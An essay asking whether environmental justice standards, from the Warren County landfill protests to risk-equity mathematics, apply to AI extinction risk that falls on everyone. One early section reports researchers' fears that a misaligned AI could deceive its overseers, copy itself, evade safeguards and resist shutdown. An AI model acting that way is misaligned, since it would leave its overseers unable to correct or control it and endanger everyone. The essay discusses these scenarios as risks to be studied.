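# Whether environmental justice standards apply to a catastrophic AI risk shared by all of humanity

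## What environmental justice demands and how AI could endanger everyone

Environmental justice is the demand that a society share environmental harms and benefits fairly and that the people affected take part in the decisions. The term also names a social movement that began in the United States among communities living beside landfills and waste plants that mostly served other people. Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI), the chance that AI systems kill every human being, is a much newer worry. In both cases, a few decision-makers create a hazard that many more people live with, usually without having been asked. This similarity raises the question of whether standards written for landfills also apply to a danger that all of humanity shares.

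### A landfill in Warren County

In 1978 a transformer company in Raleigh, North Carolina, began dumping waste along rural roads in fifteen counties to avoid the cost of proper disposal. The waste contained polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), toxic compounds then common in electrical equipment. The company's owner went to prison, and the state had to find somewhere to put the contaminated soil. By 1982 it had chosen a landfill site near Afton, a small community in Warren County, where most residents were Black. Police arrested hundreds of people during the protests that followed, and the state built the landfill anyway. It finished decontaminating the site only in 2004, after spending millions of dollars. Many accounts of the environmental justice movement start with those protests.

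Writers on environmental justice usually divide its claims into three demands, all of which arise in the Warren County case. Fair distribution means that no group bears more than its share of environmental harm while others benefit. A say in decisions, or procedural justice, means that the people who will live with a hazard take part before anyone decides where it goes. Equal respect, or recognition, means that officials value those people's lives and knowledge as much as anyone else's.

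Meeting one demand does not guarantee the others. If North Carolina had chosen the landfill site by a lottery among its hundred counties, each would have had the same chance of getting it. Many people would call that fair distribution, but no county would have had a say in the decision.

### From a demand to a standard

In 1994, President Bill Clinton issued Executive Order 12898, which directed federal agencies to identify and address "disproportionately high and adverse" effects of their work on the health or environment of minority and low-income populations. E&E News noted in *Trump scraps Clinton-era environmental justice order* that many people regard the order as a milestone in federal efforts against unequal exposure to pollution.

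President Donald Trump revoked the order on 21 January 2025 through Executive Order 14173, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump Administration Environmental-Justice-Related Executive Orders*. A day earlier he had rescinded Executive Order 14096, President Joe Biden's supplement to it, as the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2025) records. Clinton's phrase is still worth examining closely because it states compactly what a test for environmental injustice looks like.

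A working standard needs a comparison group, a threshold of harm, a procedure and a remedy. The word "disproportionately" implies a comparison group but doesn't name one, and the choice of group can decide the case. Comparing Afton with the rest of Warren County may give a different answer from comparing Warren County with the whole state.

The words "high and adverse" set a minimum level of harm. Suppose a plant adds 50 cancers per million people over a lifetime among its neighbours, ten times the 5 per million it adds in the rest of the county. Whether the neighbours' risk is also high depends on the regulator's threshold. The US Environmental Protection Agency has long treated roughly 100 in a million as the upper end of what it accepts from toxic air pollutants. By that standard, the neighbours' risk is disproportionate but not high.

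Procedure covers who must look for such effects, at what stage, and whose views they must hear. The remedy is what follows a finding, such as a refused permit, a different site, better filters, compensation, or a clean-up. Clinton's order was weakest on remedy because, under its closing provisions, it created no right that a person could enforce against the government in court.

### How AI could kill or ruin very many people

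People who worry about AI catastrophes mostly have one of three routes in mind, the best known being loss of control. Developers train AI systems on examples and rewards instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so a system may end up pursuing aims its makers did not intend. A capable system with the wrong aim would have a reason to avoid correction, because switching it off would stop it from reaching that aim. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports researchers' fears that such a system could deceive its overseers, copy itself, evade safeguards and resist shutdown. People might then die because they stood in its way or because it took the land and energy they need to live.

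The concern is greater if AI takes over the work of improving AI, because development could then move too fast for humans to check. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of the companies building the most capable AI systems called this a real risk and asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing development. Paul Christiano formerly led OpenAI's work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. He expects humanity to permanently lose control of any superintelligence (an AI far more able than people at nearly everything) built without more robust alignment, and Axios quotes his view that "most people could die" as a result. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

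An AI system could be dangerous without wanting anything, just as a chess program has no desire to win and will still take an opponent's queen. This is the usual answer to a common first objection, that a machine has no desires and so cannot want to kill anyone. The mathematician Timothy Gowers raised a similar objection in early 2025. Gowers (2026) recounts in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that by October 2026 he had come to see his earlier objections as the kind that people who have studied the subject answered long ago. The answer about desire still leaves open how likely training is to produce a system with a dangerous aim and the means to pursue it.

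Even an AI that follows instructions could be misused, making it much easier for a small group to design a biological weapon or disable power grids and other critical infrastructure. In a comment published alongside *Pacing the Frontier*, the computer scientist Dawn Song points to tests in which AI agents have already found and exploited real software vulnerabilities. These tests don't show that AI could help shut down a country's electricity, and they are even weaker evidence that it could help make a pathogen, which also takes laboratory work.

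Of the ways AI could endanger everyone, extreme concentration of power would involve the fewest deaths. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse to cooperate. Someone who controlled AI systems able to do all that work might not need them, and could hold power permanently. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked AI researchers what worried them most, and 3.9% named control of AI by a few dominant actors, slightly more than the 3% who named existential risk.

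### Extinction, catastrophe with survivors and ordinary harms

These routes begin differently, but for questions of fairness it matters more how they end, especially whether anyone survives. Extinction is an event that kills every human being. A catastrophe with survivors kills or ruins very many people, but not all. Ordinary harms are the damage that AI does in everyday use and production without a catastrophe, such as a biased hiring tool, a lost job, a leaked medical record, or a data centre that raises its neighbours' electricity bills.

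Loss of control could cause extinction or leave survivors, as Christiano's "most people" implies. An engineered pandemic would probably leave survivors too, since it would have to reach every remote island and polar station to kill everyone. A permanent dictatorship would leave nearly everyone alive but ruin most of their lives.

AI's ordinary harms most resemble the landfill, because they plainly fall on some people more than others. A large majority of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed worried that AI would affect some members of the public more negatively than others, and almost all thought regulators should consider its effects on different groups. In free-text answers, respondents most often worried about malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

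### How likely people think a catastrophe is

In September 2026, risk estimates that AI researchers share among themselves reached a mass audience. Jacob Coxon resigned from the frontier developer Anthropic over the danger of human extinction, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #81*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at above 10%. Hubinger was giving a personal view about future systems and called the current risks low, as Maxwell (2026) notes in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*.

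Other estimates range from almost zero to near certainty. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports the extremes secondhand, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives figures from a large 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts.

| Whose estimate | Date | What the number covers | Estimate | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | above 10% | Axios |
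| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel-winning AI pioneer | before September 2026 | AI causes human extinction | 10–20% | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 2025 | things go "really, really badly" | 25% | Axios |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | median 5%, mean 16.2% | *Views on AI Existential Risk* |
| Yann LeCun, AI pioneer and sceptic | by August 2025 | "doom", with no fixed definition | below 0.01% | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
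| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | by August 2025 | "doom", with no fixed definition | 99.9% | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |

Only Hubinger's and Hinton's figures are about extinction alone. The survey question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, which people could survive, and Amodei's phrase could cover almost any disaster. So subtracting one row from another does not give the chance of a catastrophe with survivors.

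Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, criticised the survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, objecting that questions framed this way promote the idea of AI as an existential threat. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey by noting that it asked four differently worded questions about outcomes like extinction, and that three had medians of 5% and the fourth 10%. This answers the charge that a single odd question produced the result, but it is a weaker reply to Dietterich, because all four questions presented respondents with a similar outcome.

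O'Donovan and colleagues go further and doubt that AI researchers have any special knowledge of such probabilities. Their own 3% is the share of respondents who named extinction as their single greatest worry, not an estimate of its probability. Someone who puts extinction at 5% can consistently worry more about misinformation. The 4,260 respondents also answered in June and July 2024, so the figure can't show opinion after the advances of 2025 and 2026.

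Estimates also depend on who answers. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience gave a mean of 50.5% on a question adapted from the 2023 survey, and *Views on AI Existential Risk* attributes much of the gap to who chose to attend. The format of the answer can have a larger effect than any other factor. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, respondents who gave a percentage put human extinction by 2100 at a median of 5%, and asking for a one-in-so-many chance instead changed the estimate by a factor of about 750,000.

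All these numbers are judgements, not measured frequencies like those an insurer has for house fires. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, points out that nobody has ever seen an AI-caused extinction and that no field has a record of predicting one, so an expert's percentage suggests a precision it lacks. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, similarly objects to the authority that a figure of 10% lends to claims about extinction. Both are right about the precision, but the risk could still be large, because missing data are as compatible with a high chance as with a low one. Gowers, who does not try to persuade anyone of a particular position, joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how worried he ought to be. He calculates that lowering the probability of extinction by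 a tenth of a percentage point would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

The disagreement over the probability matters less when the estimates are compared with an environmental standard. LeCun's ceiling of 0.01% is 100 in a million, which is also the Environmental Protection Agency's upper limit for cancer risk from toxic air pollutants. Every other estimate in the table is at least several hundred times higher. The comparison is rough because the agency's limit covers cancer risk over a lifetime, while LeCun's figure has no stated period.

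The comparison group looks like the harder part. Most North Carolinians did not live near Afton, and Warren County's complaint rested on the difference between its residents and everybody else. A group is harmed "disproportionately" only if some other group is harmed less. An AI system that killed every human being seems to leave no such group, because it would kill the staff and shareholders of the company that built it along with people who had never used it.

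## Whether a risk that falls on everyone can be an unfair burden

The missing comparison group supports a simple argument against applying environmental justice to extinction:

1. A burden is environmentally unjust only if it falls more heavily on one group than on another.
2. Extinction would kill everyone, so it would not fall more heavily on any group.
3. Extinction therefore cannot be environmentally unjust, however bad it would be.

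A disparity ratio is one group's risk divided by a comparison group's. The polluting plant's neighbours have ten times the added cancer risk of the rest of the county, so their ratio is 10. Extinction by definition kills everyone alive at the time, so each person's chance of dying in an extinction caused by AI is the chance that it happens. The ratio between any two groups is therefore 1, and neither better data nor a rise in that chance from 5% to 50% would change it.

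The neighbours' risk was disproportionate but not high. A 5% chance of extinction is 500 times the Environmental Protection Agency's usual limit, but it isn't disproportionate because everyone shares it.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of its two premises. One is that the hazard reaches everyone equally. Sociologists and historians have argued since the 1980s about whether any hazard does, and their debate helps show where the premise holds. The other premise, that unfairness always requires a difference between groups, has had less scrutiny and is weaker.

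### Beck's democratic smog

In *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, the opening chapter of *Risk Society* (1986), the German sociologist Ulrich Beck made the best-known case that modern hazards wear away the difference between rich and poor. In his account, industrial societies fought mostly over who got the wealth. As hunger became less pressing in rich countries, people also began to fight over who got the hazards of producing wealth. His slogan was "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic." A rich family can buy better food than a poor one, but both drink from the same water supply and breathe the same air.

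Beck also thought that hazards eventually return to the people who produce or profit from them, which he called the boomerang effect. German farmers increased their use of artificial fertiliser from 143 kilograms per hectare in 1951 to 378 in 1983. Grain yields only doubled in that time and potato yields rose by a fifth, while intensive farming wore out the soil the farmers depended on. Pesticides that rich countries sold abroad came back to them in imported cacao beans and tea leaves.

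Beck's worst case was a nuclear world war, which would destroy the aggressor along with everyone else. He noted that this boomerang effect would exist only once the war had happened, when nothing would be left. Unlike a farmer, who can change course when his soil starts to fail, people who risk causing extinction get no warning from their own losses, although smaller accidents might give them one.

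But Beck wrote in the same chapter that some central kinds of risk still followed an old pattern, in which "wealth accumulates at the top, risks at the bottom". Cheap housing tends to be near factories, and people with money can move away. He saw extreme poverty and extreme risk attract each other across countries too, since companies had moved hazardous industries to places with low wages. One of his examples was the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which had killed 3,000 people by the end of the first week, according to a press report he quoted.

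Beck was also suspicious of averages. A German expert council had reported that the population's exposure to lead was "not dangerous on average", but added that children near industrial sites sometimes had dangerous concentrations. Beck compared this to saying that two men ate an apple each on average when one of them ate both. A disparity ratio of 1 between two large groups can likewise hide unequal exposure within each group. Extinction is one of the few hazards where this can't happen, because nobody in either group fares better than the average.

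Critics thought Beck had generalised from extreme cases. Mythen (2005), in *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?*, objects that he kept returning to a few examples, such as nuclear accidents and genetic technology, and treated the worst imaginable accidents as typical of modern risk. Curran (2013), in *Risk society and the distribution of bads*, traces Beck's rejection of class to the same habit. Curran argues that once a theory recognises that hazards vary in severity and predictability, wealth becomes more important as hazards multiply, because the better-off pay to avoid the danger and other people have to face it.

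These are good objections to the slogan about smog, but they don't apply to extinction. Curran's argument depends on hazards that come in degrees, so that the rich can buy more safety, for instance a house upwind of the factory. An event that kills everybody has no milder version for them to buy. Mythen objects to using total catastrophe as a model for other risks, and that gives no reason to doubt the model when the risk is total catastrophe.

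In *Risk, class, crisis, hazards and cosmopolitan solidarity/risk community*, Beck (2013) answered that he had never predicted growing equality. He now argued that class was "too soft a category" for the inequalities that global risks create, including those between countries that produce a risk and countries that suffer from it. So even Beck offers little support for the view that a hazard is fairly shared because it crosses every border.

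The difference between producing a risk and suffering it matters even when everyone suffers equally. Oğuz Özgür argues in *Rethinking Risk Society from the Global South* that Beck's universal language cannot explain how unequally people produce, displace, govern and live with risks. If AI killed everyone, people would still have had unequal power to create or prevent the danger.

### Lifeboats for the rich

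There was a similar dispute over climate change. In *The climate of history* (Eurozine, 2009), the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty argued that a critique of capitalism could not fully explain the climate crisis, because warming threatens conditions that human life needs under any economic system. Unlike in the crises of capitalism, he wrote, "there are no lifeboats here for the rich and the privileged". He cited a drought in Australia and fires in wealthy parts of California as evidence. Critics often overlooked his statement, just before the lifeboat sentence, that climate change would worsen inequality and that some people would gain for a time at others' expense.

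In *The geology of mankind?*, Malm and Hornborg (2014) argued that it is a mistake to describe warming as the work of a species, because humankind in general did not create the fossil-fuel economy and does not keep it going. They also expected the rich to have lifeboats for "as long as there are human societies on Earth".

Chakrabarty (2016), in *Whose Anthropocene?*, quotes one of his critics, Jessica Barnes, who pointed out that a fire does less harm to households with insurance, fire protection and a car to escape in. He replied that rich and poor "are not affected in the same way, but they are all affected". He agreed that a collapse of the human population would hurt the poor much more, but argued that runaway warming that led to a mass extinction would not serve the rich either. He found it ironic that scholars on the left shared the confidence of rich people who expect to buy their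 way out, and asked why rich nations would ever act on global warming if the rich could do that.

Malm and Hornborg have the stronger argument about a catastrophe that leaves survivors, and Chakrabarty concedes most of it. Everyone may be affected, but some people will have far better chances of surviving than others. The two sides don't disagree about extinction, because Malm and Hornborg predicted lifeboats only for as long as human societies last, and extinction would end those societies.

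*A bunker of one's own* describes super-rich people who are organising to flee and shelter from the collapse of the natural world. If anyone survives in one of these bunkers, the event is by definition not extinction.

Malm and Hornborg's point about who causes the danger applies even more strongly to AI than to climate change. Billions of people burn fossil fuels, though in very different amounts, while only a few companies train the most capable AI systems. People who pay for chatbots help fund that work, but they don't decide what to build next. So it is misleading to say that humanity is endangering itself with AI, even if an AI catastrophe would kill everyone.

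Chakrabarty also wrote that a nuclear war would have been a conscious decision by powerful states, whereas climate change is an unintended result of what people do. This distinction is harder to apply to AI, because nobody would have intended an extinction through loss of control, but the companies involved would have chosen to build the systems after hearing the warnings, some from their own staff.

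### When more danger looks like more fairness

Nobody can know in advance whether an AI disaster would leave survivors, so each person faces both a risk of extinction and a risk of a catastrophe that some people survive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and a separate 10% chance of causing a catastrophe with survivors. The catastrophe would kill 20% of people who have good shelter and 60% of people who don't. Someone with good shelter then has a 7% chance of dying, 5% from extinction and 2% from the catastrophe. Someone without it has an 11% chance, 5% from extinction and 6% from the catastrophe. The risk without shelter is about 1.6 times as high, and all of the difference comes from the catastrophe with survivors.

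If the chance of extinction rises to 50% and everything else stays the same, the two totals become 52% and 56%, and their ratio falls to about 1.1. By this measure, a large increase in everyone's chance of dying makes the distribution of AI risk much fairer.

That can't be right. The mistake is to assume that only disparity can make a burden unjust. Economists have more refined measures of risk equity than a simple ratio, but using them would not correct that assumption.

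### Why climate justice theory left extinction out

Philosophical writing on climate justice seems to give that assumption some support. Philosophers in this field rarely mention extinction, although climate protesters often talk about it. The reason might be that these philosophers think extinction, however terrible, is not a matter of justice.

McLaughlin (2024), in *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, has a better explanation of why theorists of climate justice left out extinction. They usually set a limit on the damage that warming may do and then ask how to share the costs of staying within it. Philosophers disagree about the limit. Simon Caney considers a strict version, on which warming must not worsen inequality within or between generations, and a looser one, on which everyone must still be able to get basic goods such as food and healthcare. Darrel Moellendorf's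 limit, which many regard as the least demanding, is that warming must not set back the fight against global poverty. All these limits forbid harms much milder than extinction, so theorists never had to discuss extinction separately.

McLaughlin also considers whether philosophers ignored extinction because they thought climate change could not cause it. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, finds it hard to see how even 13°C of warming could directly cause extinction. McLaughlin doubts such confidence, since there is little research on very high temperatures and warming could also cause harm indirectly, for example by making wars more likely. In any case, philosophers were already ignoring extinction before most of the reassuring claims appeared.

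A rule about AI could limit the risk of extinction in the same way. Any absolute limit on the danger a company may impose, even one much looser than the limits for toxic air, would prohibit a 5% chance of killing everyone. Nobody would need to show that another group faces a lower risk.

McLaughlin reopens the subject because governments have not kept within the limits. Once theorists stop assuming that everyone will do their duty, they have to think about what happens when warming goes much further. He considers three ways they could include extinction in their theories.

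One of them relies on the value of humanity. The philosopher Johann Frick argues that humanity is worth sustaining for its own sake, so whoever endangers it commits a wrong beyond the harm to individuals. McLaughlin suspects that this adds little, because the suffering that would come with any climate-driven extinction is already a much stronger reason to prevent it. He also worries about treating humanity as a single thing with one set of achievements. Climate justice deals largely with what some people have done to others, and many indigenous groups have already suffered the loss of life and culture that others now fear for the whole species. Both worries apply to AI. The deaths of everyone alive would be reason enough to object, and a phrase like "the future of humanity" can hide whose future the speaker means.

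Samuel Scheffler takes another approach. He imagines people learning that nobody can have children any more, so humanity will die out with those now alive. He expects that much of what they do would lose its point, even though none of them would die early. If he is right, a threat to humanity's future wrongs living people by making it harder for them to find value in their lives. McLaughlin compares this with what young people say about climate change. Many believe that humanity is doomed and report fear and anger, but most have not fallen into the general apathy that Scheffler describes. His scenario fits AI even less well, because the people in it are certain of the end, and most estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction are well below 50%.

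McLaughlin finds it most promising to ask what the danger of extinction would permit people to do about it. Some activists say that the stakes justify going beyond peaceful civil disobedience. One is Andreas Malm, also a party to the lifeboat dispute, who defends sabotaging fossil-fuel equipment and letting down the tyres of SUVs. McLaughlin takes the argument seriously but doesn't say which tactics are justified, and he notes the worry that an appeal to extinction can seem to justify anything. His approach also doesn't explain what makes the danger unjust, and activists who resist it as an injustice need to know that it is one.

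Frick and Scheffler each try to explain what is wrong with causing extinction, and neither compares one group with another. If either is right, an act can wrong people even when everyone bears the same risk.

### Complaints that need no comparison

The idea that justice needs no comparison is old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most plausible core definition of justice comes from a sixth-century collection of Roman law, which describes it as the will to give each person their due. In "Noncomparative Justice" (1974), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg divided justice into two forms according to what determines a person's due (Wang Li and Liu Xuan, *比较性还是内在性*, 2019).

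A comparative complaint is that someone is treated worse than other people. A noncomparative complaint is that someone is treated worse than they have a right to be, however others are treated. A worker who earns less than a colleague for the same job has a comparative complaint, which the employer could remove by cutting the colleague's pay. A prisoner who did not commit the crime has a noncomparative complaint, which would remain even if more innocent people were locked up.

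The argument against applying environmental justice standards to a shared risk works only if environmental justice consists entirely of comparative complaints, but the movement's best-known statement of its aims also includes non-comparative demands. In October 1991, delegates to the First National People of Color Environmental Leadership Summit in Washington, D.C., adopted seventeen Principles of Environmental Justice. The second principle calls for public policy free of discrimination and bias, a comparative demand. The fourth calls for universal protection from nuclear testing and toxic waste. The sixth demands that companies and governments stop producing toxins, hazardous waste and radioactive materials altogether, so a company could not satisfy it by spreading its waste evenly across the country.

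The sixth principle's demand to stop producing toxic waste is probably partly a response to disparity. Such waste tends to end up near people with little power to refuse it, and stopping production is the surest way to protect them. That reason doesn't carry over to extinction, because nobody can shift extinction onto someone else. But disparity can't account for all of the Principles. The eighth affirms the right of all workers to a safe and healthy workplace, and workers in a dangerous factory could appeal to that right even if everyone in the building, including the manager, ran exactly the same risk.

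### Poisoning the rich district

Suppose the plant's neighbours live in a poor district with 50 extra cancers per million people, while a rich district across the county has 5 per million. After years of complaints, the county allows a second plant in the rich district, and the figure there rises to 50. The risks are now equal, but people in the poor district are as likely to get cancer as before, and people in the rich district are more likely to. Philosophers call this levelling down, because it produces equality only by making some people worse off. If the poor district had objected only to the disparity, the second plant would have resolved its complaint.

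Someone who values equality can reasonably reply that the county may now be better in one respect, since its pollution no longer falls only on the poor, and still be worse overall. But something other than disparity must then make it worse, and the obvious explanation is that people in both districts have a claim not to be poisoned. This reply keeps equality as one value among several but gives up the premise that a burden is unjust only if it is unequal.

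There is also a practical case for exposing the rich to risk. Beck thought that spa towns would strongly support pollution control if the law required them to publish their smog levels. Chakrabarty expects rich nations to act on climate change mainly out of enlightened self-interest. A plant in the rich district might lead to stricter rules within a year or two, which would benefit the poor district too.

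This case depends on there being time after the harm for the rich to demand better rules. Fear of extinction may lead people to act before it happens, and frontier developers, who would die too, have that reason to be cautious. Sharing the danger doesn't by itself entitle them to impose it. But if fear doesn't prevent extinction, everyone is permanently levelled down and no one is left to change the rules.

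### Whether this is just safety ethics

One objection to the appeal to noncomparative complaints is that they rest on ordinary safety ethics, which holds that nobody should expose others to a serious chance of death without a very good reason. Doctors and engineers accepted that rule long before 1991, and someone who had never heard of Warren County would have the same objection to a 5% chance of killing everyone. On this view, the rest of the Principles repeat that rule, and the movement's own contribution was the comparison between communities, which doesn't apply when everyone would die.

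The risk to the plant's neighbours is within the regulator's limit, so they have no complaint under a purely numerical safety standard. They have a grievance only because they bear more risk than the rest of the county. A risk of human extinction is intolerable even without such a comparison, and making one adds nothing to the objection.

So the counter-reply is right about why killing everyone would be wrong, but it is less convincing as a reason to leave environmental justice out. A movement can rely on a principle that it did not invent. Trade unions did not discover that people should not die at work, but they argued about who should enforce the rule and who should answer for breaking it. The sixth principle similarly makes past and present producers of toxic materials strictly accountable to the people for cleaning them up and containing them. A numerical limit on danger does not establish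 to whom the producer must answer.

That kind of accountability would have to change for extinction. Producers would have to answer to the public while the danger was still only a risk, since nobody would be left afterwards to demand a clean-up. Comparing groups becomes useful again at that stage. A resident of Afton and the chief executive of a frontier developer have the same chance of dying in an extinction, but only the chief executive has much say over whether to run the risk.

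## What mathematical measures of fair risk say about extinction

A disparity ratio doesn't measure how many people die together. In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), the decision theorist Ralph Keeney distinguished the concern that some people face more risk than others from the concern that a great many may die at once. By his definitions, an extinction risk is perfectly fair and also as catastrophic as a risk can be.

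### Why equal risks can mean bigger disasters

Keeney's model has N people, each with some probability of dying from a hazard. The sum of those probabilities is the expected number of deaths. Very different hazards can have the same expected number. For example, one certain death among a hundred people and a 1% chance that all hundred die both give one expected death.

Risk equity is a preference for equalising people's individual chances of dying. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, define it through a transfer that narrows the gap between two people by moving some risk from the more exposed to the less exposed, without changing the total or reversing their order. A hazard is perfectly equitable when everyone has the same chance of dying from it. Risk equity is an ex ante idea because it concerns people's chances before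 anyone knows the outcome.

Catastrophe aversion is a preference for avoiding many deaths at once when the expected number of deaths is the same. It is an ex post idea because it concerns the outcome itself. The model represents it with a concave value function, which makes each further death worse than the one before. If d deaths have a value of −d², one death scores −1 and two deaths score −4. An accident that kills two people is then worse than two accidents that kill one each.

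Keeney proved that the two preferences conflict whenever people's risks are independent, meaning that one person's death makes nobody else's more or less likely. If two people's chances of dying are 1/2 and 1/4, the chance that both die is 8/64. Moving a 1/8 chance of death from the more exposed person to the other leaves each with a 3/8 chance and raises the chance that both die to 9/64. The expected number of deaths stays at 3/4, but the expected score on the −d² scale falls from −1 to about −1.03.

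Transferring a risk of size δ from the person at higher risk (p₁) to the person at lower risk (p₂) changes the chance that both die from p₁p₂ to p₁p₂ + δ(p₁ − p₂ − δ). This is an increase as long as δ is smaller than the gap between the two risks. The same arithmetic shows that a square has the largest area of any rectangle with a given perimeter. The result holds when there are other people in the population, as long as their risks are independent too.

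Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, illustrates the conflict between sharing risk equally and avoiding catastrophe with a group of 1,000 people. If two of them each have a 1/2 chance of dying and the other 998 have none, at most two people die. If everyone instead has a 1/1,000 chance, the expected number of deaths is still one, but the worst case is now 1,000 deaths. That worst case is so improbable that few people would give up the fairer arrangement to avoid it. When risks are independent, sharing them equally usually adds very little chance of catastrophe.

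### When people's risks rise and fall together

Real catastrophes tend to have a common cause, so people's risks are correlated. Bernard and colleagues give the chance that two people both die as p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)), where ρ, the correlation between their risks, is 0 when the risks are independent and 1 when the two people always live or die together. If each person has a 3/8 chance of dying, the formula simplifies to (9 + 15ρ)/64.

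| Individual risks | Correlation | Nobody dies | Exactly one dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/4 | 0 | 24/64 | 32/64 | 8/64 |
| 3/8 each | 0 | 25/64 | 30/64 | 9/64 |
| 3/8 each | −0.6 | 16/64 | 48/64 | 0 |
| 3/8 each | 1 | 40/64 | 0 | 24/64 |

All the rows have the same expected number of deaths, and those with equal risks are perfectly equitable. Yet the chance that both people die ranges from zero to 3/8, depending only on the correlation. Keeney's conflict can therefore disappear or become much worse when risks are not independent.

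*Shared Destinies and the Measurement of Social Risk Equity* (Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli, 2008) describes a case in which risks can be made equal without making a disaster more likely. A hurricane may destroy one of two cities, each with fifty residents. The government can protect one city completely, or split its budget and halve the risk in both. The chance that fifty people die is the same either way, but splitting the budget gives everyone the same risk. In other cases, a technology that makes risks more equal can also make a disaster more likely. Bernard and colleagues mention a car navigation system that makes good and bad drivers more equally safe, but has a software fault that could crash every car on the same day.

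Suppose each of eight billion people has a 5% chance of dying. If the risks are independent, about 400 million people die, and the total almost certainly falls within 100,000 of that figure. If the risks are perfectly correlated, there is a 95% chance that nobody dies and a 5% chance that everyone does. The expected number of deaths is 400 million in both cases. An equity index based on individual chances of death also gives both cases the same perfect score, even though humanity could go extinct only in the second.

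Extinction is the extreme case in this model. Bernard and colleagues prove that, for any given set of individual chances of dying, the most catastrophic distribution is the one in which deaths are most strongly correlated. A hazard that kills either everyone or nobody gives each person the same chance of dying. For a given expected number of deaths, the most catastrophic hazard is therefore always perfectly equitable.

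### Four passengers and a lifeboat

Perfect correlation is not always the worse option. Gajdos and colleagues imagine a sinking boat with four passengers and a lifeboat designed for two. The skipper, who will go down with the boat, can hold a fair lottery for the two places, in which case exactly two passengers die. Or he can let all four board, with a 1/2 chance that the lifeboat sinks and all four drown. Either way, each passenger has a 1/2 chance of dying, and the expected number of passenger deaths is two.

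Someone who is averse to catastrophe will choose the lottery, because it guarantees two survivors. Someone who thinks it fairer for people to share a common fate will let everyone board the lifeboat. Someone who cares only about the expected number of deaths will have no preference.

Both of the stronger preferences have everyday counterparts. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) includes an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a family of four must fly and knows that one of four aircraft is defective. If they take separate planes, one of them will certainly die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a 3/4 chance that they all live and a 1/4 chance that they all die, leaving none of them to grieve. Schelling thought society should encourage them to fly together. The President and Vice President of the United States, by contrast,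 travel separately so that one crash can't kill both.

Taken literally, Schelling's argument would make extinction preferable to a disaster with survivors, since extinction leaves no mourners. That is a good reason to doubt that it applies on this scale. A family that dies together leaves behind friends, colleagues and a world that carries on. Humanity is more like the President and Vice President, because it matters greatly that somebody survives. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) makes a similar economic argument that people can hedge against individual deaths by having children, but can't hedge against extinction that way.

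Gajdos and colleagues also think that people care how many others they die with, and that hardly anyone prefers to die alone. They show that two hazards can have the same individual chances of death and the same distribution of deaths but differ in how many people risk dying alone. They suggest that dying with others is an advantage only when the number who die is not substantial, so on their view it would not count in extinction's favour.

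Extinction also shows no unfairness when we compare people's outcomes instead of their chances, because everyone dies. Some formulas that penalise unequal outcomes even give a better score to a gamble in which either everyone lives or everyone dies. Rheinberger and Treich discuss an example with two people and two possible coin tosses. One toss decides whether both live or both die, and the other decides which one of them lives. With a square-root weighting, and a value of 1 for living and 0 for dying, the first toss scores 0.5 and the second 0.25.

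### What people choose when asked

The first test of whether ordinary people are averse to catastrophe seemed to give a clear answer. As Rheinberger and Treich describe it, *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (Hammerton et al., 1982) asked respondents to consider a group of 100 people. They could sacrifice one anonymous person to save the other 99, or let each of the 100 face an independent 1% chance of death. Of the 118 respondents, 100 approved of the sacrifice.

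The gamble has about a 37% chance of killing nobody, a 37% chance of killing one person and a 26% chance of killing two or more. So most respondents gave up a good chance of no deaths to rule out multiple deaths. If the victim is picked at random, everyone has a 1% chance of dying under both options, so the question measures only attitudes to the number of deaths. The respondents' choice therefore doesn't show that they cared little about equity.

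The result did not hold up well. When Keller and Sarin repeated the test, 42 of 53 people preferred the gamble. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies of this kind. Thirteen point towards accepting catastrophe, three point towards aversion and three are mixed. In one study, researchers asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single London Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Only 20% agreed, and 67% thought the separate accidents were worse.

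Wording also strongly affects people's choices. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem about a disease that threatens 600 people, 72% chose to save 200 for certain when the options were described in terms of lives saved. When the same options were described in terms of deaths, 78% chose the gamble in which all 600 might die.

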